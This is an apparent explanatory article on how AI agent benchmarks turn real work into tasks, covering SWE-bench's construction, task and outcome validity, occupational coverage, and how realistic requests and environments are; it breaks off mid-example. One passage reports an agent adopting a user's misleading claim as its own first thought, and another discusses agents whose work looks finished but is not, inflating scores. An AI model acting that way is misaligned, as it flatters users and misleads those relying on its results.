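# Realistic and simplified tasks in AI agent benchmarks

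## What an agent benchmark task is made of and why it is simplified

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and seeing the result of each step before it takes the next. A language model by itself only produces text. It needs a scaffold to open a file, run a program or click on a web page. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so any measurement of an agent measures the model and scaffold together.

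An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks that the agent passes. Most of the tasks are proxy tasks, which are simplified versions of real work, and researchers treat the scores as a sign of ability at the work itself. The best-known example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether language models can repair code, using 2,294 problems from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. The best model tested in the paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. The same team's follow-up, SWE-agent, let a model explore and edit the code step by step and reached 12.47%. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that by mid-2025 Claude 3.7 in a custom scaffold had reached 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked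 subset of 500 problems.

That is a very large rise in under two years, even allowing for the cleaner subset. How much of a programmer's job the benchmark covers is a separate question that depends on what the designers left out when they turned work into tasks.

### The five parts of a task

Designers can simplify any of five things, and they can do so more or less independently:

1. The choice of task: which pieces of work enter the benchmark, and which ones the designers pass over as too long, too vague or too hard to mark.
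2. The request: the words that tell the agent what to do.
3. The environment: the files, software, websites and records that the agent can see and change.
4. The other people: the customers, colleagues and reviewers whom a worker would question, persuade or obey. Many benchmarks have none. Some use a simulated user, an AI model that plays the customer or colleague.
5. The grader: whatever decides if the agent succeeded, which may be a set of program tests, a comparison with a stored answer, an AI judge or a person.

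### One bug, from report to test item

Django is a popular Python framework for building websites. Its code includes two validators that check whether a new username contains only permitted characters. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a ticket on the project's public bug tracker, that both validators accepted names ending with a line break. They compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` marks the start of the text and `$` the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break. Grosse suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, where `\Z` matches only at the end of the text, and called the change trivial.

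The fix still took several people. Someone on the project accepted the report as a bug, and a contributor submitted a patch as a pull request, a proposed code change that maintainers review and then merge or reject. A reviewer objected that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The contributor found that `^` and `\A` behave alike in these two validators, so he or she put `^` back and kept `\Z`. The maintainers merged that version, and Django's published source code contains `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

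To build their benchmark from such histories, Jimenez and colleagues gathered 93,139 pull requests, 16,914 of them from Django. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. For each one, they installed the code as it stood before the change, added the pull request's new tests and ran them, then applied the human fix and ran the tests again. They kept only pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped those that would not install and those whose tests called functions introduced by the human fix, since nobody could guess those functions' names from the bug report. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

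The username bug was among them, and a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, lists it as `django__django-11099`. The item contains the text of Grosse's report, a pointer to the code just before the fix, the merged fix (the reference solution), the new tests, and two lists of test names. The agent receives only the report and the old code.

The "fail-to-pass" list names the tests that must start passing. This item has three, two of which check the ASCII and Unicode username validators, as expected. The third checks the help text of a different validator, and nothing in Grosse's ticket connects it to line breaks. The list was compiled automatically and includes any test that failed in the run before the fix and passed in the run after it, whatever the reason. The "pass-to-pass" list names tests that already passed and must keep passing, here mostly checks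 on password rules in the same test file. In the typical SWE-bench item, one test must start passing and 51 must keep passing.

To mark an attempt, the grading program restores the old code, installs it, adds the project's tests, applies the agent's edit and runs the test files. The agent passes only if every test on both lists passes. A missing result counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit.

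*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes one agent's run on this item. The agent identified the quirk of `$` when it first read the validator file. It wrote two scripts to reproduce the bug, both of which failed because Django's settings were not configured, and then a third that tested the patterns on their own. It changed both validators to the pattern Grosse had suggested and confirmed that they now rejected a final line break, but it never showed that the old pattern had accepted one. In the real project, the first draft also appears to have used `\A`, which was removed after the reviewer objected. Since the two patterns behave alike here, the tests give the same result for the draft and the finished work.

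| Step in the project | What the test item holds | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the bug | The full report, including the suggested fix | The chance to ask the reporter a question |
| The project accepts and assigns it | Nothing | Deciding whether it is a bug, and whether it is worth anyone's time |
| A contributor writes a fix | The old code, for the agent to edit | Writing tests that will satisfy the project |
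| A reviewer objects | Nothing | Defending the patch, or revising it |
| Maintainers merge the fix | Two lists of tests | Judgement about style, upkeep and fit with the rest of the code |

The task deliberately omits the discussion. Jimenez and colleagues stored comments from before a pull request's first commit in a separate "hints" field, which they did not use in their experiments. They excluded later comments because these might reveal the solution. The field is empty for the username bug. The task does include the suggested fix, and some researchers have called such suggestions a leak. Brand and Denain disagree because good bug reports often contain a suggested fix and many projects ask for one. They seem right, because removing the suggestion would make the task harder and less like the original.

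### Why designers simplify

The most obvious reason to simplify is money. Jimenez and colleagues ran GPT-4 on a random quarter of their benchmark because the full set was beyond their budget, and they released a 300-item "Lite" version for others with limited budgets. Manual work was another constraint. A separate software installation for every item would have been the most reliable, but it took too much work to set up by hand, so they made one for each release version of each project and discarded the items that failed to run.

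A benchmark must also give the same result when it is rerun months later. Jimenez and colleagues copied every project's code to their own repositories so that changes to the originals could not break an item. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends freezing the whole environment on the day of release. It reports that OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer use, ran some tasks on live websites, and changes to the sites' layouts and addresses broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. As a result, the benchmark understated one leading agent's performance there by 28 percentage points. Even frozen tasks need some checking. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on only the 484 of 500 items that the group has validated on its own machines.

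Automatic scoring matters because human graders are slow and expensive, and two graders may disagree. Code is easier to score automatically, since projects already come with tests. But choosing tasks that are easy to score has also made the tasks simpler. SWE-bench contains only changes that came with tests, and Brand and Denain observe that this filter favours small, isolated bugs.

A fair comparison of models keeps everything else the same, and a difference in scaffold alone can make the results misleading. According to Brand and Denain, DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Epoch AI's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with the Agentless scaffold. GPT-4o solved 33.2% with Agentless. The two models are therefore about 24 points apart in the same scaffold, but they look equal if DeepSeek's score with Epoch AI's tools is compared with GPT-4o's Agentless score. The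 SWE-bench team now runs a "Bash Only" leaderboard, where all models use the same plain command line, so that people can compare models rather than whole products.

Finally, a simplified task can isolate one skill. Fixing a bug involves finding the right place in the code and knowing what to write there. Jimenez and colleagues separated the two by varying what the model saw. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the items when an ordinary search program picked the files, and 4.8% when it was given exactly the files that the human fix had edited. It solved 5.9% when the researchers also hid most of the code in those files apart from the lines around the human edits. The bugs and tests were the same throughout, so roughly two thirds of the final figure came from help with searching. Jimenez and colleagues point out that an engineer gets no such help, but the artificial version makes it possible to estimate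 how much of the difficulty lay in the search.

The same method can also make a single part of a task messier. *XYEval* (2026) reused the Django username bug and added a misleading suggestion to the request, in which the user blames the login forms and says that the validators are working as designed. An agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then described the user's wrong idea as its own first thought.

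### What realism asks for

Most of this is hard to reconcile with real work, whose goals are often open. Brand and Denain note that people who request software changes may describe them vaguely and rely on the engineer's experience to fill in the rest, whereas the human annotators who selected SWE-bench Verified removed issues with unclear descriptions. This was sensible for marking, but it also removed the work of figuring out what the requester wants.

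Real work also comes with irrelevant material, which can measurably lower a model's success rate. In the search experiment, Jimenez and colleagues increased the amount of code the search program supplied from about 13,000 tokens (word fragments) to 50,000. The share of the needed files that reached the model rose from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22% because the useful code was mixed with a great deal of useless code. The size of this effect will not carry over to current agents, since the percentages are tiny, the model is very old, and current agents search for themselves. The experiment does show that removing only irrelevant material from a task can make a model look more capable than it is.

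Conditions also change while people work. A colleague merges a change that conflicts with the patch, or a website moves a button. Website changes like this broke OSWorld's tasks, but they are ordinary in an office, where the worker looks for the new button and carries on. Some agents may well have coped with the new layouts too, but the grading scripts failed because they often looked up page elements by their old names.

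Tests also leave out judgements about code quality. Jimenez and colleagues warn that passing tests does not guarantee good code, since the models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than the human ones. Claude 2's patches averaged 19.6 lines, against 44.1 for the human fixes to the same problems. Many of the human fixes also improved the code's structure and prevented later problems, which tests written for the reported bug don't measure, although a shorter patch may still be better.

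Each of these features makes a benchmark harder to design, but some add much more difficulty than others. An open goal has no single stored answer, a changing environment is hard to repeat, and judging quality usually requires a person or a model. Irrelevant material is easier to include. SWE-bench gives the agent a full codebase, averaging 3,010 files, and the tests run just as they would on a smaller one. A designer can therefore make some parts of a task realistic long before it is practical to do the same for the others.

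### Three ways for a task to mislead

A pass tells us about an agent's ability only if several conditions hold. Zhu and colleagues define two of them. Task validity means that a task can be solved if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent did the task. Both build on an older idea from testing theory, construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

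A hypothetical bookkeeping benchmark can go wrong in all three ways. Suppose every task consists of adding up columns in a clean spreadsheet. Even if the sums are fair and the marking is perfect, the benchmark lacks construct validity, because a bookkeeper's job is largely to decide which column an entry belongs in and to chase missing receipts.

Now suppose the designers write a better task, which is to find the one invoice among forty that the firm paid twice, but accidentally leave a file named `duplicate_invoice_1047` in the folder. An agent that understands nothing about payments can get the answer from the file name, so task validity fails. Task validity would also fail if the password to the accounts program had expired, because then even a capable agent could not succeed. One way to catch tasks that are too easy is to run a do-nothing agent, a program that returns immediately without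 acting, and check which tasks it passes.

Finally, suppose the designers have cleaned up the folder and the grader searches the agent's reply for "1047". An agent that lists all forty invoice numbers passes without having found anything, while one that correctly answers "number 1,047" fails because of the comma. The false pass and the false fail are both failures of outcome validity.

Fixing one link does not fix the others. Better tests for the Django bug would improve outcome validity, but a benchmark made of such bugs would still provide little evidence of whether an agent can design a new system. These faults are common. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found task validity problems in seven and outcome validity problems in seven.

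### Ranking and level

A benchmark can be good for comparing models but bad for estimating how much work they can do, or the reverse. A firm choosing between two models only needs the scores to rank them correctly, while a firm deciding how much work to hand over to a model needs the score to indicate what share of that work the model can do.

A little algebra shows how. Let *p* be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, *a* the rate of false passes among the tasks it did not solve, and *b* the rate of false fails among those it did. The score is then

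*s* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*).

If *a* and *b* are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, a higher *p* always gives a higher *s*, so the ranking is correct even though the scores are off. For example, if *a* = 10% and *b* = 5%, an agent that solves 60% of the tasks scores 61%, and one that solves 40% scores 44%. The gap between them is 17 points instead of 20. The ranking can change if the error rates differ between agents. Suppose the weaker agent more often produces work that looks finished but is not, so that its false-pass rate *a* is 40%. It then scores 62% and ranks above the stronger agent.

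Benchmark errors have distorted both agents' rankings and their scores. Zhu and colleagues report that incomplete tests made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard wrong. Across benchmarks, they found scores that were too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms.

Even with perfect marking, the score *p* would be a share of the benchmark's tasks, not a share of a job. In SWE-bench Verified, annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the fixes and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They judged that only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. These estimates may be low. When the research group METR had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" fixes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four is a very small sample. If fixes of this kind fill a fifth of a programmer's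 week and an agent can do 80% of them, the agent can cover 16% of the week. The benchmark measures only the 80%, so estimating the fifth requires a separate study of how programmers spend their time.

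## How benchmark tasks are drawn from real work

A benchmark score reflects only the work that the benchmark's designers sampled. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares the work sampled in 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total, against the whole US labour market.

### Which occupations the tasks come from

The comparison needs a common list of human work, which Wang and colleagues took from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into their duties. They arranged the list as two trees. The domain tree branches from 23 job families, such as Business and Financial Operations, into occupations, such as accountants, and then into single duties, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The skill tree branches from four broad kinds of activity, such as interacting with others,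 into 41 narrower ones.

Many benchmarks consist of thousands of similar tasks, so the team drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little. This left 10,288 tasks to map. GPT-5 then compared each task's instructions with the trees and listed every path, from root to leaf, that the task involved, sometimes several for one task. Two people checked the mappings of 90 randomly chosen tasks, and agreement with the model was about 90% for both trees.

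Wang and colleagues define the coverage of a tree as

*c*(*E*, *T*) = |*φ*(*E*)| / |*P*(*T*)|,

where *E* is a set of benchmark tasks, *T* is the tree, *φ*(*E*) is the set of different paths that the tasks touch, and *P*(*T*) is the set of all paths in the tree. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. Those percentages correspond to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills. SWE-bench alone covers three job families and seven skills.

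Coverage counts a path as soon as one task touches it, so a single legal task raises coverage as much as a thousand would. The imbalance is visible only in a count of tasks per job family. The Computer and Mathematical family, mostly programming, has far more tasks than any other, although it accounts for just 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital by the team's estimate, yet it gets 1.4% of the examples. Legal work is 70% digital and gets 0.3%, and architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and gets 0.7%. Skills are also unevenly represented. Getting information and working with computers dominate the benchmarks but represent less than 5% of employment, while dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs, is largely absent.

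The number of tasks is only a rough measure of effort, since three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) account for 68% of the 72,342 tasks, while the Remote Labor Index, whose projects take freelancers days, contributed nine. The domain tree also includes physical work such as manufacturing, which tests of computer work can't be expected to cover fully. The 88% figure for management comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to label every duty as either digital or physical, even those that are hardly either, such as calming an angry employee. The share of management work that an agent could attempt on a computer is probably lower, but it would have to be far lower for 1.4% of the examples to seem proportionate.

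Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, arguing that designers favour work they can specify in a few sentences and check easily. They infer this from the imbalance itself, which could have other causes. AI researchers know programming first-hand, and open-source projects publish their whole history, which law firms do not. The way designers built particular benchmarks is better evidence, because it shows which tasks they discarded and why.

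### Buying finished projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects that clients had already paid for. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes the procedure. The two organizations bought the projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, each of whom had worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on the site. Each project became a package containing a prompt adapted from the client's brief, the input files, and the freelancer's finished work, which serves as the reference solution. Reviewers checked that the instructions and files were complete and that nothing in them identified the client.

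Buying finished projects from freelancers is cheap. The freelancers received $41 on average for a project that had cost its client about $600. The index's 240 tasks therefore cost just under $10,000, not counting any that the designers bought and rejected, whereas commissioning the same work new would have cost about $144,000. Brand and Burnham worry that people with too little incentive to create realistic tasks may leave out some of the nuance. That seems likely here, because $41 is enough to buy the files but probably not enough for a freelancer to spend an afternoon reconstructing what the client said on the phone.

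The index includes only real projects whose results raters can judge by looking or listening, so it consists mostly of multimedia work. One public task, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations, took the freelancer 60 hours. Another, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, took 30. Translating a contract or preparing a set of accounts is also paid remote work, but raters can't judge the results at a glance.

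Reusing old work can also leak the answers, because some of the finished projects are on the web, where an agent with a browser could find them. The designers keep a list of blocked addresses, but archives and other sites may hold other copies.

### Tasks written by professionals

Most office work never appears on freelance marketplaces, and employers rarely share their files, so OpenAI had professionals write tasks modelled on their jobs for GDPval. According to Brand and Burnham, the company started from the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. About five people contributed to the average task, and both human reviewers and language models checked it over several rounds. One filter removed tasks that seemed likely to take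 only about five minutes.

In a typical GDPval task, the agent plays a supervisor at a private investigation firm and has to compile a report on an insurance claim from two field investigators' reports and some images. Experts who did the tasks needed seven hours on average, so doing all 1,320 once would take more than 9,000 hours of professional time. Building tasks this way costs much more than buying old files, but it lets the designers decide what to cover. Wang and colleagues found that the 220 public GDPval tasks touch 11 job families and 24 skills, the widest range of any benchmark they examined, while the 12,251 shopping tasks in WebShop touch two families and five skills.

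However, written tasks can become outdated. More than half of GDPval's tasks depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham found two whose links no longer work. Another 5% or so assume a date that has passed. One is to write a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which an agent can now do by looking up what happened.

APEX-Agents covers fewer occupations but gives agents more irrelevant files to search through. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, had investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers create 480 tasks from scratch. Each task comes with a file system in which most of the material is irrelevant. In one task, the agent must calculate the present value of payments to shareholders if a company converts to a real estate investment trust, using documents stored among files about unrelated companies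 and projects. About 90% of the tasks require a written answer, and the rest require a file.

Mercor's reviewers also used language models to make the tasks harder. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them, but it makes the sample less typical. A banker's ordinary week includes many tasks that current models would find easy, and such revisions remove or change them. A score on APEX-Agents therefore probably understates how well an agent would do on the average request in those jobs, though Brand and Burnham say it is unclear by how much.

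A published task can also end up in a model's training data. Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of professional work, deals with this by rotating its tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a new public set appears about every six months, as private tasks become public and old public ones are retired. The official leaderboard uses only private tasks. Programs compare the agent's work with hidden reference answers and report both the share of tasks it fully completed and an average score that includes partial credit. Scoring without an AI judge is repeatable, but it requires every task to have a result that a program can compare with a stored answer, such as a correct total.

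*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) kept 98 of the 647 tasks that experts proposed, or 15.1%. The experts drew these tasks from published papers and from their own unpublished projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Automated checks looked for missing information and for mismatches between a task's prompt and its marking criteria. Independent experts then judged whether each task was scientifically valid, realistic, fully specified and resistant to shortcuts. Finally, the team ran agents on the tasks to confirm that the tasks could be completed and graded in the set-up.

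Tasks had to be realistic, but a realistic task could still fail the other conditions. For example, a scientist who joins a project halfway through seldom gets a full specification. The remaining tasks still require the agent to decide how to process imperfect data and which conclusions the evidence supports. The best combination of model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, averaged 57.4 out of 100.

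### Tasks rebuilt from users' sessions

A professional who sits down to write a task has to imagine what somebody would want from an agent. A company with an agent product can look it up. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, built 200 tasks from the sessions of people who used DuMate, a commercial agent. They worked in four steps:

1. They put the events of each session back in order and kept only what the user could see, such as messages and files. They discarded sessions with a single user message and those with little use of tools or files.
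2. With help from Claude Opus 4.8, they chose one request in the session as the task and drew a cut-off just before it. Where the user had refined the request over several messages, they merged these into one self-contained instruction.
3. They restored the user's files to their state at the cut-off. If an essential file was beyond recovery, they dropped the task.
4. Reviewers compared each task with the original session. They kept it only if it was faithful to the request, solvable from the files, and free of private data and of anything that the original agent had produced in response.

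The tasks are more mixed than those in most benchmarks. Of the 200 tasks, 159 combine at least two broad kinds of work, such as writing and web research, or writing and coding. Business is the most common subject.

The resulting tasks still leave out part of the real work. A user who sends four messages has often worked out what to ask for by reacting to the replies, so merging the messages gives the agent information at the start that the user had only by the end. Reviewers also removed requests whose meaning stayed unclear, as the annotators of SWE-bench Verified did with vague bug reports.

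Niu and colleagues restored some of the difficulties of real work in other ways. They ran each task in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, without the special software the task might need. They interrupted the network for several seconds at a time and made the first attempt to read text from an image fail. They also left the users' irrelevant files in place. In a separate experiment, they added more by choosing up to ten files in each task and generating distractors for each one, such as outdated versions, duplicates and copies with conflicting figures.

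The experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 in five scaffolds. A checklist determined 30% of each 100-point score, and an AI judge determined the other 70%. At the highest level of clutter, Hermes lost 20.1 points, Claude Code 18.5, OpenCode 10.5, OpenClaw 9.5 and DuMate 1.7. A benchmark without clutter would not show these differences. Since the model was the same throughout, most of an agent's resistance to clutter seems to come from the software around the model.

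DuMate's small loss may also be due to the source of the tasks. They come from DuMate's own users, and its developers have had good reason to tune it to similar requests and files. This may also help explain why DuMate had the highest score with each of the four models that Niu and colleagues tested, reaching 85.5 with Opus 4.8. A benchmark drawn from one product's sessions is better for comparing models within that product than for comparing the product with its rivals.

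Tasks drawn from user sessions are also biased toward work that people think an agent can do, and reviewing the tasks cannot remove this bias. A manager who would never trust an agent with a salary negotiation, for example, does not start a session about one. Sessions are therefore a good sample of the work people already delegate to agents, but not of all the work in their jobs. In DuMateBench, 163 of the 200 tasks involve generating content.

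### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

Alibaba.com, a marketplace for trade between businesses, offers a rare count of what such a process leaves out. Its Accio team, which makes an AI agent for merchants, built a benchmark called RealReplicaBench from its users' conversations. The Chinese technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克, in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, an article on how often agents fail at real work, sets out the stages:

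| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Complete conversations between users and the agent | About 1.6 million |
| Workflows that the team extracted from them | 200,000 |
| Workflows of high commercial value, after grouping | About 2,000 |
| Tasks that the team could reproduce and whose outcome it could decide | 107 |

In *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?*, Zhang (2026), the president of Alibaba.com, gives the same figures for the conversations, workflows and final tasks. He uses the benchmark's newer name, CommerceAgentBench.

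The benchmark has one task for every 15,000 conversations. Most of that reduction has little bearing on realism, because thousands of merchants ask for much the same thing and a benchmark needs only a few examples of it. The last cut matters more. The team had already identified about 2,000 workflows as commercially valuable, and it kept roughly one in nineteen because the others were too hard to repeat or to mark. Advice on which product to launch next year, for example, might be very valuable to a merchant, but no program can check at the time whether it is right. Wang and colleagues inferred this kind of selection for convenience from labour-market figures, and here the team applied it as an explicit rule.

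A task can be messy and still be checkable. 数字生命卡兹克 describes an example in which a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails and has to move a project for an aluminium laptop stand forward that day. The requirements are scattered over ten emails, and the quantity changes along the way. Twenty suppliers have sent quotes. Some use more than one email address, and some different firms have similar names, so the agent has to compare factory addresses, phone numbers and bank details. It must find the qualified supplier with the lowest cost per delivered unit, label only that quote, flag three suspicious emails that request payment to a new account, draft a reply, schedule a meeting and write a summary.

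The clutter is convincing, but the ending is designed so that the result can be marked right or wrong. The summary has to be in JSON, a structured format that programs read easily but few purchasing managers would want, and exactly one supplier is correct. In a real purchase, two quotes might be equally defensible, or Dana might prefer the slightly more expensive firm because it delivered on time last year.

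A task counts only if every check passes, and this one has 42 checks in 23 groups. An agent with a 98% chance of getting each group right would pass the whole task only 63% of the time, if the groups were independent. The best score on the benchmark is close to that. The blogger 数字生命卡兹克 reports that Claude Opus 5 completed 65 of the 107 tasks, or 60.7%, while Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third place with 53. Zhang, writing in September 2026, gives a top score of 61.7%, which is one task more. The blogger contrasts these results with scores above 70% on DeepSWE, a test of large changes to software projects, and concludes that agents are much further along in coding than in commerce. That may be true, but long chains of all-or-nothing checks can produce low scores from agents that get nearly every step right. A single wrong step can still be serious, though, if it leads a merchant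 to pay a fraudster.

The scaffold also affects the results. Two models passed more than half of the tasks with a general open-source scaffold, while six did with Accio's own scaffold, which its developers designed for commerce.

Zhang wants businesses to use such results to decide which workflows to hand over to agents and which to supervise. He reports that no model led in every category. The best model at market research and requests for quotes fell behind on claims and on the rules for product listings. This is a sensible way to use a benchmark, but the 107 tasks are divided among seven categories, with about 15 in each, so a single task moves a category score by more than six points. The results also apply only to workflows like those kept in the final round of selection.

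### Three benchmarks side by side

Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and GDPval in February 2026. The table adds later scores where they exist.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240, of which 10 are public | 480, all public | 1,320, of which 220 are public |
| Source | Paid freelance projects | Written by experts and made harder for models | Written by experts |
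| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Format | One prompt, one delivery | One prompt, one delivery | One prompt, one delivery |
| Grader | People, comparing with human work | AI judge with a rubric | People, comparing with human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |
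| Later best score | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 43.5% (Claude Opus 5) | – |

The hours are not quite comparable because they were collected in different ways. OpenAI had experts do the GDPval tasks, Mercor did the same for only some of the APEX-Agents tasks, and the freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index reported their own hours from memory or records, though those hours do correlate with what clients paid. More hours also don't mean more valuable work. The multimedia projects take long because they involve many fiddly details, and two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the $600 clients paid for the average freelance project.

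Supplying only the necessary files is less artificial in some jobs than in others. A freelancer who has never met the client starts with a brief and a folder, so the clean packages of the Remote Labor Index resemble the original work fairly well. In GDPval's task for an account manager at a medical equipment firm, the agent receives a price list and a request for a quote. A real account manager would have to find the current price list among old ones and remember what the firm promised this customer last time. APEX-Agents includes some of that clutter. But Brand and Burnham point out that all three benchmarks separate the task from the company's wider policies and strategy, and that removing private data tends to simplify the files.

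All three also use a one-shot format, in which the agent receives a fixed prompt, works alone and delivers once. Nobody answers its questions along the way or sends the work back. This format lacks what *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, calls "work persistence", meaning that responsibility continues after delivery because someone has yet to approve the result or because later events may force a revision. Tasks in one-shot benchmarks end on delivery, even when the original project involved several rounds of comments.

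Some benchmark tasks are more persistent, and agents find them hard. 数字生命卡兹克 describes VibeLifeBench, a benchmark from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Its 200 tasks each last several weeks and cover areas such as renting a home, fitness and business travel. Claude Opus 5 has the best score, averaging 32.5% over three runs. VibeLifeBench also differs from the office benchmarks in subjects and marking, so length alone may not explain the low score.

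Scores on the three office benchmarks have changed at very different rates. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent produced work at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of the projects. A one-hour limit per task and a lack of relevant software held the agents back at first. The designers then extended the time and installed more programs, but the best score in February 2026 was still only 4%. Brand and Burnham expected agents to take longest to do well on this benchmark. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

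Scores on APEX-Agents have risen more slowly. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43.5% for Claude Opus 5, with one attempt at each task. Opus 5 is an older model than Fable 5.2, so the nearly equal scores on the two benchmarks do not show that their tasks are equally hard.

On GDPval, judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the human expert's in 60% of cases and rated the two as equal in another 14%. The combined 74% is best read as a minimum for current models. Even in February, Brand and Burnham thought Claude Opus 4.6 might do better in an official test, because it had clearly beaten another version of GPT-5.2 when the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ran the public tasks separately. Much stronger models have appeared since.

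## How the request to the agent is worded

Most coding benchmarks give the agent a bug report or feature request from a public project. People write these for maintainers who may never have met them and may not reply for days, so they have good reason to explain a lot. A developer typing to a coding agent has less reason to, because they get an answer in minutes and can correct a misunderstanding straight away.

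### What people type

The best public evidence of what developers type is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of logged sessions with coding agents. The logs come from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose developers had installed a tool that records their sessions. The dataset holds almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts, and about 69% of it comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers who volunteer to publish their sessions are early adopters, as Baumann and colleagues point out, and other users may write differently.

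In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared these prompts with the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that draws on larger codebases. They used an earlier snapshot of 5,851 sessions and took only the first request from each, since a benchmark agent also gets only one. Of these, 1,589 were requests to write new code or fix a bug. They removed 871 of those, mostly text that an AI model or another tool had produced, which left 718.

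They sorted the contents of each request into types based on GitHub's standard forms for reporting issues. A bug report can contain five types:

| Type of information | Real bug-fix requests that include it | Benchmark bug fixes that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement: what goes wrong | 99.8% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour: what should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps: how to make the bug appear | 8.9% | 66.9% |
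| Environment: operating system, software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information: links, dates and so on | 26.9% | 47.8% |

A feature request can contain three types of content: the feature itself, the motivation for it, and additional information. The motivation appeared in 8.9% of real feature requests and 96.1% of those in the benchmarks. Across both kinds of request, 88% of real prompts contained only a problem statement and, in some cases, additional information, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks. About 87% of the real prompts were casual in style, while 94% of the benchmark tasks were formal.

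Real requests are not always short, though. They averaged 1,427 characters, probably because some developers paste in long error messages. The averages in four coding benchmarks ranged from 1,672 to 2,776. The 88% figure also describes only what people typed, not everything that agents received. About a third of the 1,589 requests (523) were plans that Claude Code had written in its planning mode. Kim and colleagues removed them, which makes sense in a study of how users write, but the plans presumably spelled out far more than the user had.

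### One task in several versions

To measure how much leaving out information hurts agents' performance, Kim and colleagues needed the same coding problem in several wordings. GPT-5.4 sorted the text of each benchmark task into the types above without changing it. It then rephrased the sorted text as casual, confident instructions, the most common style among the real prompts, but left code, error messages and file paths unchanged. Researchers can combine the pieces into a request with any mix of information. The starting code, the reference solution and the tests stay the same in every version.

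This works only for tasks that already have every type of information. Of 1,229 tasks, 302 did. Another 101, all bug fixes, lacked only the environment details, which the team copied from the software set-up the agent runs in. An AI judge, which the team had checked against human ratings, rejected 22 tasks, leaving 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests, or 381 in all. These are somewhat harder than the tasks left out. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them in their original wording and 63.0% of the rest.

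One of the bug fixes concerns Sphinx, a program that builds documentation websites. It reported a duplicate when a glossary contained two terms that differed only in their capital letters. A request with all five types of information could read:

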